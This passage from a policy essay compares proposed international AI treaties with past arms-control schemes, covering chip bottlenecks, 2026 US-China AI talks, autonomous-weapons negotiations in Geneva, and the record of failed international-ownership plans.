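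Trained models are a further problem because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them and run the model without repeating the training. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that exceeded their main training limit by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. The AI chip business is also already large and profitable, unlike the atomic industry of 1946, which would make it much harder for an authority to take over.

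Scher and colleagues also hope that engineers will develop devices that let a chip run existing models but stop it from training forbidden ones. The consultants had similar hopes for "denaturing" plutonium, which turned out to be impossible. The draft treaty is more cautious than the consultants' report. It cites an estimate that secure devices would take two to five years to develop and requires physical inspection in the meantime. If inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

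Chips could give inspectors a place to start, much as thiodiglycol does for inspectors looking for mustard gas. They are a weaker basis for a monopoly, because a determined government could build its own factories and better methods would reduce the number of chips it needed. Uranium did not remain a reliable bottleneck for long either.

A bottleneck also helps governments that want to keep a technology to themselves, as the United States and its allies tried to do with uranium in 1945. The United States now restricts exports of AI chips, and these controls were still in dispute when President Trump met President Xi Jinping in November 2026, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

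### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials valued the talks partly for what they could reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. Soviet delegates objected to the arms census of 1949 because it could reveal the same kind of information about their country, and this concern gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

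The first talks had taken place by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A summit in Washington that week ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government kept the usual term.

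The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now the agreement is a promise about use, like the Geneva Protocol, but it has no published text.

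By November 2026, states had discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 21 November, a review conference in Geneva gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The states will not decide whether the text is binding until the experts have drafted it.

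The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also describes this split between the majority and countries that already have the technology. The split resembles the divide over the arms trade in the 1920s, when the producers' reluctance mattered more than the number of countries in favour. Even a binding instrument might not provide for inspectors. An earlier protocol to the same convention bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons but sets up no inspectorate.

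### Two readings of the record

No plan for international ownership of a weapon or its industry has ever come into force. Governments officially proposed six of the nine schemes that involved international ownership or management, and all six failed. Sceptics can cite this record, but by itself it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each proposal had had an independent one-in-four chance of success, all six would still have failed about 18 per cent of the time.

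The reasons these plans failed are more discouraging than the number that failed. Strong countries did not want to hand over something valuable to a body that rivals might influence. The Ruhr Authority and the Coal and Steel Community gained power over a basic industry only because Germany had been defeated or Europe was integrating, and neither condition applies to the United States and China. A consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI would require both countries to close or transfer some of their most important companies.

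Supporters of international limits can answer that some agreement has to be the first of its kind. In 1932 experts called international inspection of chemical factories "impossible in practice", but a treaty providing for it came into force in 1997. Governments have also returned to the idea of strong control for one technology after another, which suggests that it was more than a brief reaction to Hiroshima. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods early.

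The record is a good argument for inspection but a weak one for a joint developer. Serious people repeatedly proposed international ownership, and governments kept turning it down. The draft treaty of 2025 has better precedents because it leaves the chips with their owners.

No past inspection regime did everything an AI treaty would have to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into civilian industry in the great powers, but those countries had little use left for the weapon it banned. Under START, the United States and Russia inspected weapons that both still valued highly, but these were missiles and bombers at military sites, with little connection to civilian business. An AI treaty would have to send inspectors into civilian data centres and limit a technology that its members expect to need, and the inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets.
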